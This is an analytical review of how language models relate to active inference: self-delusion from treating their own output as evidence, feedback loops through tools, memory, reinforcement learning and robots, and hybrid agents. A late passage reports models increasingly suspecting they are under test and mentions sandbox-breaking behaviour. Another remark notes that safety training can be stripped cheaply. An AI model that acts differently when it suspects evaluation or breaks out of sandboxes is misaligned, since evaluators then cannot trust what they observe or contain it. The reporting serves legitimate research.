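*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually seen the paper, so in the training text such a statement was good evidence of who wrote it. The model therefore treats its own guess as evidence and continues as though Maxwell were the author. This may well be one source of the confident errors known as hallucinations. It should matter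 less when the prompt already contains the relevant facts, because a guess then adds little to what the model can infer.

Douglas and colleagues also describe how a model can mispredict its own later actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. The model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two-thirds of all winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win. It usually avoids the better opening because it learned how often each opening wins from players who finished the game at random.

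### Marking actions and learning from them

One remedy is to keep actions apart from observations. Ortega and colleagues draw a parallel with the nervous system, which sends a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy, to the sensory system. The brain can then discount the sensations caused by its own movements, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Chat models have something comparable, markers that separate the user's text from the model's.

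Marking actions is not enough if every marked action in the training data came from an expert with a hint. A model would learn to associate the marked action "open box 1" with a 90% chance of a prize. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues that networks which take the action as an explicit input are better suited to reasoning about interventions than language models are, but concedes that this does not guarantee causal correctness. In the two-box example, such a network would learn the same 90% from the recordings.

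The model therefore also has to learn from its own actions. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. Training makes the expert's action more probable, but the game continues from the model's action. Recordings cannot replace this expert, because if the model opens box 1 and the recorded expert opened box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because in that game the hint probably pointed to box 1.

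Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on its own games, without the expert. In the card game, repeatedly retraining the model on the games it wins raises the probability of a first diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and eventually almost 1.

Another test of retraining used a small network that had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never changed, and five were different in every game. The recorded experts knew all 15, so in the recordings the lock opened as soon as the player had set the last five. The network learned to expect the same result from its own play, though it could only guess at those five. Retraining on its own games, with the failures labelled, reduced the gap between its predictions of success and the truth from 1.386 to 0.177. But it found the code in only about 17% of games, compared with 16% before, because it still lacked the information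 that the experts had.

Reinforcement learning gives language models this kind of practice, which Douglas and colleagues suggest is one reason it makes them more capable. Their experiments covered only small networks and simple games.

### Active inference agents that do not know what they did

A discrete active inference agent avoids the error because of how its model is structured. Actions enter the model only through B, which predicts what happens next, so the agent doesn't treat choosing box 1 as evidence about where the prize already was, and its belief stays at 50–50. The agent would also play the card game correctly, because it scores whole sequences of actions and three diamonds is the best sequence. But this structure prevents the error only for the agent's own choices. If a designer fitted the model to recordings of experts who had private hints, the model could learn the misleading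 90% from them.

Many active inference theorists deny that an agent has to know which actions it took. In their account of movement, the brain predicts the sensations it should receive, reflexes bring them about, and the brain needs no efference copy. The agent has to infer its own movements from what it senses.

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that remember their actions with agents that must infer them. For an action-unaware agent, each policy covers a whole episode, including the steps already taken. At each step, the agent infers the states each policy would have led it through and how well they explain its observations so far. It combines this fit with the expected free energy of the remaining steps to give each policy a probability, then selects its next action.

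In the first test, ten agents of each kind had to reach the left arm of a T-shaped maze in three moves, without knowing at the start what each action did. Apart from a few lapses, all the action-aware agents succeeded from the 33rd episode onwards, and all the action-unaware agents from the 36th. On a grid of nine squares, the action-aware agents first reached a 100% success rate after 37 episodes, and the action-unaware agents after 38. Both groups fell below 50% in some later episodes, and the action-unaware agents dropped further.

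Remembering past actions thus made little difference to success but greatly reduced computation. An action-aware agent keeps one set of beliefs about the past, while an action-unaware agent keeps one for every policy, up to 64 in the maze and 256 on the grid, and the number grows exponentially with the episode's length. The tests also made past actions easy to infer, because the agents always saw which square they were on and could usually tell how they had moved. This would be much harder for an agent with poor information about its position.

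The action-unaware agents do not know their own actions, but they are not deluded in Ortega and colleagues' sense. In their model, the policy and the starting state are independent before any observation, so the choice of policy is not evidence about the world. An agent can therefore avoid self-delusion without a record of its actions, provided its model is not built on the assumption that whoever chose them knew something about the world that the agent does not.

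### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Imitation misleads a model when the experts knew something that the records omit. Many records have no such gap. A scientific article, for example, reports what the researchers did and what happened, and usually explains why they did it. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network can learn from such records how to experiment.

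Their main task had five variables that influenced one another differently in each episode. The player had five steps to set variables and watch the effects, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The network learned only to reproduce the actions of a programmed expert. In every training episode, a certain variable had no influence, direct or indirect, on a certain other one. In the test episodes, the researchers made this missing connection the most important one.

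The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations. It had therefore learned a procedure for finding and using causes, rather than just repeating causes it had seen in training.

This success depended on several conditions:

- The records included the expert's interventions and their results.
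- The network could intervene during the test. When the researchers removed the experimental steps or let it only watch, it did much worse.
- Training covered many causal structures. The network generalized well from 1,277 of them, less well from 428 and poorly from 195.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. In a text game, the player had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward by altering objects and seeing which choices were rewarded. The prompt contained four worked games, in which only two of the three properties ever mattered. Chinchilla could handle a game in which the third mattered, but only if the worked games included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also chosen the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition. When the player in the worked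 games stopped experimenting after finding the answer, the model generalized less well, and much worse if the third property was texture.

These results do not contradict Ortega and colleagues. The expert in the main task chose its experiments without a private hint, and the network received the results that justified the expert's final choice. The equivalent in the two-box game would be recordings of experts who peek before they choose, including what they see. A model trained on these recordings could learn to peek first and use the result to win.

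Pretraining alone can therefore teach a model how to experiment, which counts against the strongest version of the passivity argument. But these tests used small causal structures, and Lampinen and colleagues expect models to learn more robust strategies if they also train by acting.

### What recent models do with their own output

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found that language models make an error similar to the one in the card game. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, and asked it to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurately the model added at turn 100, although earlier errors don't affect how to add the next number. This is probably because a model trained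 to continue text uses its past output as evidence of how competent the author is, and so continues an error-filled record with more errors.

Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected. Developers typically train such models by reinforcement learning, so the result fits the idea that practice removes the error. But the reasoning itself may also help by letting a model work through each step afresh, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

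To treat its own output differently from other text, a model has to recognize it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in the entropy of a model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible next tokens. They had Llama 3.1 70B read answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and from four other models. The post-trained model's predictions had clearly lower entropy on its own answers, while the version with pretraining alone showed no such difference. In another model, OLMo-3, the effect first appeared when developers trained it to imitate example responses, so a model can come to recognize its own text without having trained on it. Reinforcement learning later strengthened the effect.

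But recognition does not show that a model draws the right conclusions. Lower entropy means greater confidence about the next token, and a model could be confident either because it took its own guess of Maxwell as evidence or because it could predict what it was going to write. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring whether the model's estimate of a fact changes after it guesses at that fact. Asvin G. and Lindsey also note that their models were well behind the frontier, and that they did not test models using tools, where a model's own text alternates with text from elsewhere.

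*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on choosing interventions. In the main task, the output of a simulated greenhouse, data centre or other system has dropped, and the model can run 15 experiments on about 25 controls before recommending a repair. The researchers assigned each control's causal role at random, so the model cannot rely on what it has read about greenhouses. To pass, the model must recommend a repair that brings at least 90% of the improvement the best repair would, and give a largely correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

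Success varied greatly with the hidden causal structure. The table gives the percentage of cases where the repair worked, whether or not the explanation was right.

| Hidden structure | What the repair requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One control improves the reported reading but not the real output | Ignoring that control | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| The correlation points the wrong way | Moving a control against the correlation | 56 | 39 | 38 |
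| Two controls work mainly together | Combining them | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Two independent causes | Fixing both | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating by subgroup, and fixing a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the most relevant to passive training, because a model that mistook correlations for causal effects would move the control in the wrong direction. The best model got this right more than half the time. Chen and colleagues also found that models that tried a working repair almost always recommended it afterwards, so they could evidently learn from the results of their own interventions. The strongest models usually tested the right controls but failed to find the right dose or combination.

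The models had less trouble when the researchers told them which causal question to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then got all 50 questions right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 98%, although GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got 62%. For most of these models, deciding what to try was harder than interpreting what happened. All of them had been post-trained, so the results cannot show how much of either skill came from reading about other people's experiments.

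## Language models as incomplete agents, and the loops that have since closed

Pretraining gives a network no action-perception loop. Pezzulo and colleagues treat this as a deep difference between language models and living agents, but Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, consider it a difference of degree. In their view, a language model is an unusual kind of active inference agent. It has a generative model, it learns by reducing prediction error, and it acts on the world whenever someone reads or uses its output. It mostly lacks a way to perceive the effects of its actions. They expected developers to add this soon, and the difference to mostly disappear.

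A year later, Raffa and Acciai, in *Free Energy Principle and Active Inference in Neural Language Models*, still called language models passive because they learn from static data. That is true of pretraining, but it doesn't account for the effects of a model's output.

### How a text predictor acts

Kulveit and colleagues place a model's output on the action side of its Markov blanket and the text it learns from on the sensory side. They list four ways in which output changes the world:

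- People publish it on web pages.
- Users ask for plans and carry them out.
- Other software takes it as input.
- It influences how people think, for example when someone learns a concept from a chatbot.

On this view, each token is a very small action. Kulveit and colleagues follow Simon McGregor in distinguishing two senses of embodiment, having a tangible body and interacting physically with some part of the universe. A language model is embodied only in the second sense.

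Having effects is not enough to make something an agent, though. A cookbook also changes what people do and think, but the meals they cook don't change the cookbook. The argument therefore depends on the effects of a model's output feeding back to the model. In 2023 this feedback was slow. Some of the effects showed up in public text, and a new model learned from that text perhaps a year later. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models would have to be similar and capable enough to identify with one another. Otherwise one system would act and a different one would perceive the results.

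They knew of faster loops, since a model could already learn from its prompt, search the web, or train in a setting where its output affected its reward. They counted these only as minimal versions because nothing that happened after deployment changed the weights. In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) objected that a model reads each token it produces, so the loop closes at every step. Kulveit agreed that it closes while the model is running, but compared this to a short-term memory that never gets stored. Kulveit also guessed that if a network forms its deepest causal concepts during pretraining, without a loop, they will be hard to correct later.

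The same paper offers an explanation of hallucination other than self-delusion. Suppose your only sensory input were overheard conversation, and every few minutes the speakers and the year changed. If you heard that a woman had drawn her sword against some heretics, you could not tell whether this came from history, a fantasy novel or a video game. Pretraining puts a network in much the same position, so it can treat invented worlds as being as real as current events. Kulveit and colleagues suggest presenting training documents in a more stable context. Like Ortega and colleagues, they also suggest separating a model's output from its input.

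### Three routes and two predictions

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for the effects of deployed models to reach the weights:

1. A model's output enters the training data of later models, for instance because people publish it and developers do not filter it out.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions on conversations with users.
3. The model learns continuously online, with its output and users' responses updating it directly.

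Each route gives a tighter loop than the one before. A loop is tighter when it runs faster, when successive versions of the model share more of their weights, and when more of the training data comes from the model's own interactions.

Kulveit and his co-authors predicted that tighter loops would have two effects. Models would become more self-aware, because they could observe the consequences of their own actions. They would also learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody set out to make them more agent-like. In the interview, Kulveit said more bluntly that a purely predictive system is unstable and becomes an agent as more feedback flows through it.

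Judging which loops have closed since requires separating two kinds of updating. An active inference agent revises its beliefs about hidden states after every observation, but its A and B arrays only slowly, through learning. In a language model, the closest thing to beliefs is whatever the network computes from its input text, and the weights hold what it has learned, so a loop can update the beliefs without changing the weights.

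### Loops that leave the weights unchanged

In the fastest loop, a model uses tools and reads their output within a single task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports record results in web browsing, computer use and software engineering, which all require a model to track the effects of its earlier actions.

Familiar tasks are weak evidence that the loop matters, since a model may know from its training what will happen. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark removes most of that advantage by using unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is close to building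 a B array in text during the game, with the weights unchanged.

One can also test a loop by removing parts of it. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news article, describes such tests on RoboColiseum, a platform where general-purpose models control simulated robots. Removing feedback on how far each movement had strayed from the command reduced success at following instructions from 90% to 80%. The average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. In another test, GPT-6 Astra had to put a block into a box. With a record of its earlier actions, it succeeded in all four layouts tested, and without the record it succeeded in two. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same attempt to place it. Four layouts are very few, but the repetition is what one would expect from an agent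 that cannot use its own failures to correct its beliefs.

A slower loop runs through memory, from one session to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which each model practises a task five times and may save notes, code and descriptions of skills in files. Only these files are kept. Each of the ten scored episodes starts from a fresh copy of them, so nothing carries over between scored episodes. The model's weights stay fixed, and the files serve some of the functions of learned parameters in an active inference agent, but a person can read and edit them. Kulveit's comparison with short-term memory no longer fits a system like this. However, the final scores do not separate what the files contributed from what the models could already do.

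### Loops that change the weights

In reinforcement learning, a model updates its beliefs during each attempt and its weights afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues counted this as a minimal loop, but it has since become one of the main stages of model development. OpenAI lists both pretraining and reinforcement learning as sources of GPT-6 Astra's abilities.

This is a complete action-perception loop, although the environment is artificial. An active inference agent revises its transition model B when the result of an action surprises it. Reinforcement learning instead makes rewarded actions more probable, and developers usually apply the update only to the tokens the model wrote, not to the results that tools returned. In that case, the network gets better at predicting consequences only to the extent that doing so helps it earn reward.

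The loop between model generations also changes weights. Kulveit told Filan that by 2024, models from other companies often identified themselves as ChatGPT, presumably because so much text about chatbots was about ChatGPT. DeepSeek deliberately used one model's output to train others when it trained small models on a large model's reasoning. Neither example meets Kulveit and colleagues' condition that later models identify with earlier ones, because the models that called themselves ChatGPT identified with the wrong system, and DeepSeek's small models learned from another model's trial and error.

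The second route, training on what happens in deployment, is coming to factories. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Partners With Agile Robots to Embed Gemini Robotics* describes a partnership meant to feed operating data from factories and warehouses back into the training of Google DeepMind's robot models. If the plan works, what a robot does on one production line will change the weights that later control many other robots. But this will require a new round of training, so it will be much slower than correcting beliefs during a task.

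Continuous online learning would remove that delay. The memory files in Artificial Analysis' test imitate its effects without changing the weights, and the planned factory loop would update the weights, but not continuously. So in 2026 the fast loops mostly update beliefs, while weight updates mostly happen before deployment or between versions. Kulveit and colleagues were right that the gap would narrow, but the loop they described, from deployment back into the weights, is still the slowest.

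### Robots

The objection that a language model acts only on words doesn't hold when the model controls a robot. In Artificial Analysis' test, models write and run code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test has ten tasks, and each scored episode has a new room, layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

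Performance varied sharply between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. In the navigation episodes, every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model left any laundry in the washing machine.

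How a model is connected to the robot also matters. In tests that predate GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. In RoboColiseum, general models beat specialized ones at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialized controller at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Newer models may have changed this. On the index in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now rank first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot controller. On five benchmarks Playground has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on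 real robots are unsolved.

Google DeepMind takes the specialized approach. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced its latest vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and the pair succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long each one took, so the reliability of that figure is hard to judge.

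The robot's weights changed before it started work. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) cites the head of Apptronik, the robot's maker, as saying that a few weeks of further training had improved performance considerably and that little of that gain was lost on the real line. This training was a loop if the model learned from its own attempts, but passive training with a different kind of data if it learned by copying people's movements.

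None of these results refutes the claim that knowing how to move requires movement. The models had learned from images, almost certainly from reinforcement learning as well, and in Artificial Analysis' test they practised first. In one RoboColiseum episode that bears on grounding, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to carry it. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. It could make the movement, and its training data very probably included text about lifting pots by their handles, but it did not connect the two without help.

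### How far today's models meet the theory's requirements

The table compares a text-only base model, a post-trained model (such as GPT-6 Astra) that can use tools, and a similar model that controls a robot.

| Requirement | Text-only base model | Tool-using agent | Robot controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own actions distinguished | No. Its output becomes ordinary text, and the base model that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested showed no sign of recognizing its own | Partly. Markers set its text apart from tool results, and some post-trained models recognize their own text | Partly. Commands and camera images are different data, but the model must still work out which changes it caused |
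| Consequences predicted | For actions that people have written about | Yes in unfamiliar games, where it wrote out the rules and planned with them | Well enough to walk and press keys. With dishes and laundry, either prediction or control may be at fault |
| Beliefs corrected | Only by what the text in front of it happens to contain | Yes, from tool results | Yes, from images and feedback. Without its history it repeated failed actions |
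| Preferences held | No. It ranks text by probability | Yes, through training and instructions, but with no separate distribution like C | As for the tool-using agent, with the task as the goal |
| Information sought | It can imitate experiments, if something carries them out | Yes, with great success in ARC-AGI-3 and much less in the causal tests of Chen and colleagues | It can look around and practise, but success rates do not show how well it chooses what to learn |

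The last two columns describe behaviour. An active inference agent meets the requirements by design, because its designer specifies the arrays and the formula that scores each policy. Whether a trained network contains anything equivalent is a separate question. For one requirement, predicting consequences, a proof shows that good enough behaviour implies the right internal information.

### What competence implies about world models

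Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. Goals can be chained, so that the agent must achieve one thing, then another, up to a depth of n. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

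$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P̂ is the estimate recovered from those choices. Together, these probabilities are the B part of a discrete model.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a button turns on a lamp with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the lamp to come on at most 30 times in 100 presses, or more than 30 times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the likelier one. Repeating the choice with thresholds of 40, 50 and so on shows where the agent switches goals, which reveals the probability without anyone looking inside the agent.

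For an event with probability 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the formula allows an error of up to 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Agents that manage longer tasks must therefore encode more accurate models. But even a capable agent may know almost nothing about a rare event. For an event with probability 0.01, the formula allows an error of about 0.015 at depth 101, which is larger than the probability itself.

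Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

If a tool-using language model reliably completes long and varied tasks in some environment, its behaviour very likely encodes how that environment responds to its actions, whatever its training objective was. This undermines the idea that such a system could merely be imitating surface patterns. But the theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and that it can get from any state to any other. Active inference agents usually don't see the full state, and Richens and colleagues leave open what such an agent would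 have to learn about what it can't see. They also stress that an agent's choices may contain this information about the environment without the agent using it to plan.

The theorem does not apply to a base model, which pursues no goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can recover nothing about the environment from the choices of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if those choices are optimal. Such an agent might still know a great deal, but its behaviour would not prove it. Nor does the theorem imply that an agent must act to learn a world model. In the experiment, the agents learned from recordings of random actions that they had not chosen. If anything, this counts against Pezzulo and colleagues, because the agents needed a world model to be competent and could learn it from passive data, at least in an environment of 20 states.

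### Measuring agency by control over what happens next

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose to measure agency itself. They define an agent as a system whose actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and can be explained by them. As a measure, they use empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation:

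$$\text{Empowerment} = \max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; O_{t+1})$$

If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero. If each of three actions leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits.

Wilson and colleagues illustrate intermediate, low and high agency with a T-shaped maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, going left and going right have the same expected result, a fifty-fifty chance of cheese or shock, so the agent in effect has two options and its empowerment is 1 bit (intermediate agency). Both arms are traps, so if the agent enters one, nothing it does afterwards makes any difference and its empowerment drops to 0 (low agency). If it visits the cue first, all three actions lead to different known results and its empowerment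 rises to 1.585 bits (high agency).

The example shows how epistemic value can increase control. The agent plans only one step ahead, but it goes to the cue because the information there is worth one bit, and it ends up with more options. Wilson and colleagues set its beliefs about the maze by hand to the true values, so the experiment does not show that an agent could reach high empowerment by learning. It is also odd to call the result a measure of the agent, since the same agent, with the same model and preferences, scores 0, 1 or 1.585 bits depending on where it stands.

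Wilson and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Their measure assumes that the agent is free to choose any action. If the measure took preferences into account, an agent that always prefers cheese would always make the same choice, so its empowerment would be zero. The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In the pymdp library's version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so left and right look different from the start and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything.

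They tested no language model, and this last problem would be severe for one. A language model reads its own output, so every possible token leads to a different observation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice would carry log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, even if the output never left the computer. A useful measure would have to exclude the model's own text and count only what came back from tools or people. Someone would then have to estimate how those responses depend on the model's actions, which is feasible in a small simulation but would be very hard on the open web. The version based on the agent's own beliefs would also require reading those beliefs out of the network.

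### Would a tighter loop make models change the world?

Kulveit and colleagues expected the drive to change the world to come purely from minimizing prediction error. This is the weakest step in their argument. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to predict existing text. If a model's output made next year's text easier to predict, the next model would have a lower loss, but nothing in its training would trace this back to the earlier output and reinforce it. For a drive to develop, something has to reward actions for their later effects. Reinforcement learning does this, but it rewards success at a task, and a model can succeed at many tasks by making its surroundings less predictable.

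The world can still move towards a model's predictions even if the model has no drive to make them come true. Suppose people use a certain phrase in 10% of product reviews, while a chatbot, because of its fine-tuning, uses it in 20%. If the chatbot writes 30% of the reviews in the next corpus, the phrase appears in 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13% of them. The text has shifted towards the chatbot's usage simply because the chatbot wrote some of the reviews. Kulveit and colleagues mention research on such feedback loops and treat them as a special case of action. But this effect would not show that the model had learned to pursue it. Better evidence would be a model that gave up some reward to make its surroundings more predictable.

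Kulveit's remarks to Filan suggest that a drive would more plausibly come from preferences. Without them, Kulveit said, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. Animals do more because evolution fixed some of their expectations, such as a normal body temperature. Pretraining fixes no such expectations, but later training adds something similar, such as an expectation of what a helpful assistant would say. Kulveit thought this was shallow compared with an animal's needs, which shape everything it learns from birth. In support, Filan noted that people could strip the safety training from a very large model for under a hundred dollars. They spoke in 2024, when reinforcement learning was a much smaller part of training, so preferences may well go deeper now. If they do, models would change the world in pursuit of what their training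 rewarded, and how safe that is would depend on the reward.

### Would it make them more self-aware?

To illustrate their other prediction, Kulveit and colleagues imagine a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to work out which person on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would be much quicker. Filan objected that the person could also identify themselves without moving, by looking for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that such clues work but thought they were slower and less reliable than acting.

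A language model has many clues of this kind because its training text now includes a lot about language models, which makes the prediction hard to test. Newer models do suspect more often that someone is testing them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that this model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version considered the possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation.

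These figures do not show that a tighter loop caused the change. It could also have happened because newer models were trained on more text about AI evaluations and are better at detecting artificial scenarios. Frequent suspicion may also be inaccurate, since a model that suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of ordinary conversations would hardly be able to tell them apart. Finally, recognizing a test is knowledge about one's situation, while Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns the narrower ability to recognize oneself as the cause of what one observes.

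The experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey come closer to testing whether a loop is necessary. OLMo-3 began to recognize its own text during imitation training, before it had learned from any of its own attempts, which suggests that this ability can emerge without a loop. Reinforcement learning then strengthened it, as Kulveit and colleagues would predict, but the two stages also differed in their data and in what they rewarded. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same transcripts of actions and results, with one copy producing the transcripts and the other only reading them. It would then compare how well each copy picks out the effects of its own actions in a new environment.

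## Building a language model into an active inference agent

A designer can keep the arrays A to D explicit and use a language model to fill them in, whether or not a trained network contains anything like them. A designer can write the arrays by hand for the assistant that delivers reports, but this is impractical for open-ended tasks. Several groups have therefore built or proposed hybrid agents that draw on what a language model has learned from text.

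How much active inference remains in such an agent depends on which tasks the language model takes over and how the designer converts its text into numbers.

### The jobs a language model can take

Suppose a user writes to the assistant, "Board meeting in ten minutes, can you send me the Denmark report?" A language model could help at six points.

| Job | What goes in | What comes back | How to get a probability |
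|---|---|---|---|
| Turn raw input into states | The message and a list of possible states | A label such as "in a hurry", or a vector of numbers | Token probabilities of the labels |
| Supply initial beliefs (D) | A description of the task, before any message arrives | "Short 0.6, long 0.4" | Stated numbers |
| Predict observations (A) | An assumed state and a possible message | How likely that message is in that state | Token probabilities of the message |
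| Predict consequences (B) | An assumed state and an action | A description of the next state | Repeated sampling |
| Propose policies | The goal and the current beliefs | A list of candidate plans | None needed |
| State preferences (C) | The user's instructions | Outcomes with weights | Stated numbers or a ranking |

Each job can fail in a different way. When a language model sorts input into states, it loses any information the available states don't cover. If the only states are "wants short" and "wants long", the assistant cannot represent a user who wants a version that is readable on a phone. Initial beliefs from a language model describe a typical user, which does little harm as long as later observations can correct them. Errors in predicted consequences accumulate because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. If every step is right 95% of the time and the errors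 are independent, a ten-step forecast is entirely right only about 60% of the time.

Proposing policies looks like the safest job for the language model because the agent still scores every plan itself, though it can score only the plans it is given. If the model suggested only delivering the short version or the long one, the assistant would never ask, even if asking would score much better. If the model instead sets the agent's preferences and misreads an instruction, the agent will competently pursue the wrong goal.

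If designers skip the likelihood model A and ask the language model directly what the user probably wants, given the message, the answer combines the prior, the evidence and the step that puts them together. When the answer is wrong, nobody can tell which of the three was at fault. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) describes a guessing game in which an ordinary program, rather than the language model, computes the exact belief by eliminating every candidate that conflicts with the answers so far.

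### Four ways to get a probability

Token probabilities are the most direct source, since a language model computes them anyway, and they suit A particularly well. If the user replies "just the headlines", the designer can have the model score these words twice, once after a text in which the user wants the short version and once after a text in which the user wants the long one. If the log probabilities are −9.2 and −11.4, the reply is e^2.2, or about nine, times as likely from a user who wants the short version as from one who wants the long one. With a 50–50 prior, Bayes' rule gives a belief of about 90% that the user wants the short version. The length of the reply hardly matters, because both scores are for the same words.

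Token probabilities are less reliable for multiple-choice questions, where the wording and order of the options can change the result. They can also overstate a model's certainty when it reasons before answering. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model gives it, so the last token looks nearly certain even if another run would have reached a different conclusion. Some companies also don't give users access to token probabilities.

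The designer can capture this variation between runs by asking the model the same question many times and counting the answers. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar measure, which rates a model's confidence as high when its sampled answers agree and low when they are spread out. But a model that makes the same mistake every time will be rated fully confident. Sampling can also miss rare outcomes. An outcome that the model produces 2% of the time will be missing from 20 samples about two times in three. If the designer then sets its probability to zero, the agent treats the outcome as impossible, and no later evidence can change that. Adding a small amount to every count avoids this problem, but the size of that amount is arbitrary.

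A designer can also ask the model for a probability directly. This takes one query, works with any model, and covers events that have no obvious wording to score. However, nothing forces the probabilities to be consistent. In separate queries, a model might put the short version at 70% and the long one at 50%.

Finally, the model can rank the options in words. This may be easier than giving numbers, but a ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. In the report example, a ranking that puts asking above guessing isn't enough to work out how annoying the agent's questions would have to be before guessing became the better plan.

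### Wen's agent made of sentences

Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, gives the language model all six jobs. Numeric arrays, Wen argues, are hard to read, hard to design and hard to scale, so the agent should keep its generative model in ordinary language. The examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which one has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another:

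- A holds hypotheses about what the agent should observe in a given state, for instance that a grid with diagonal symmetry has matching elements on either side of the diagonal.
- B holds accounts of what actions do, such as that "rotate" turns a pattern clockwise by 90 degrees and preserves its structure.
- C holds value statements, such as a wish for simple solutions that satisfy all the test cases.
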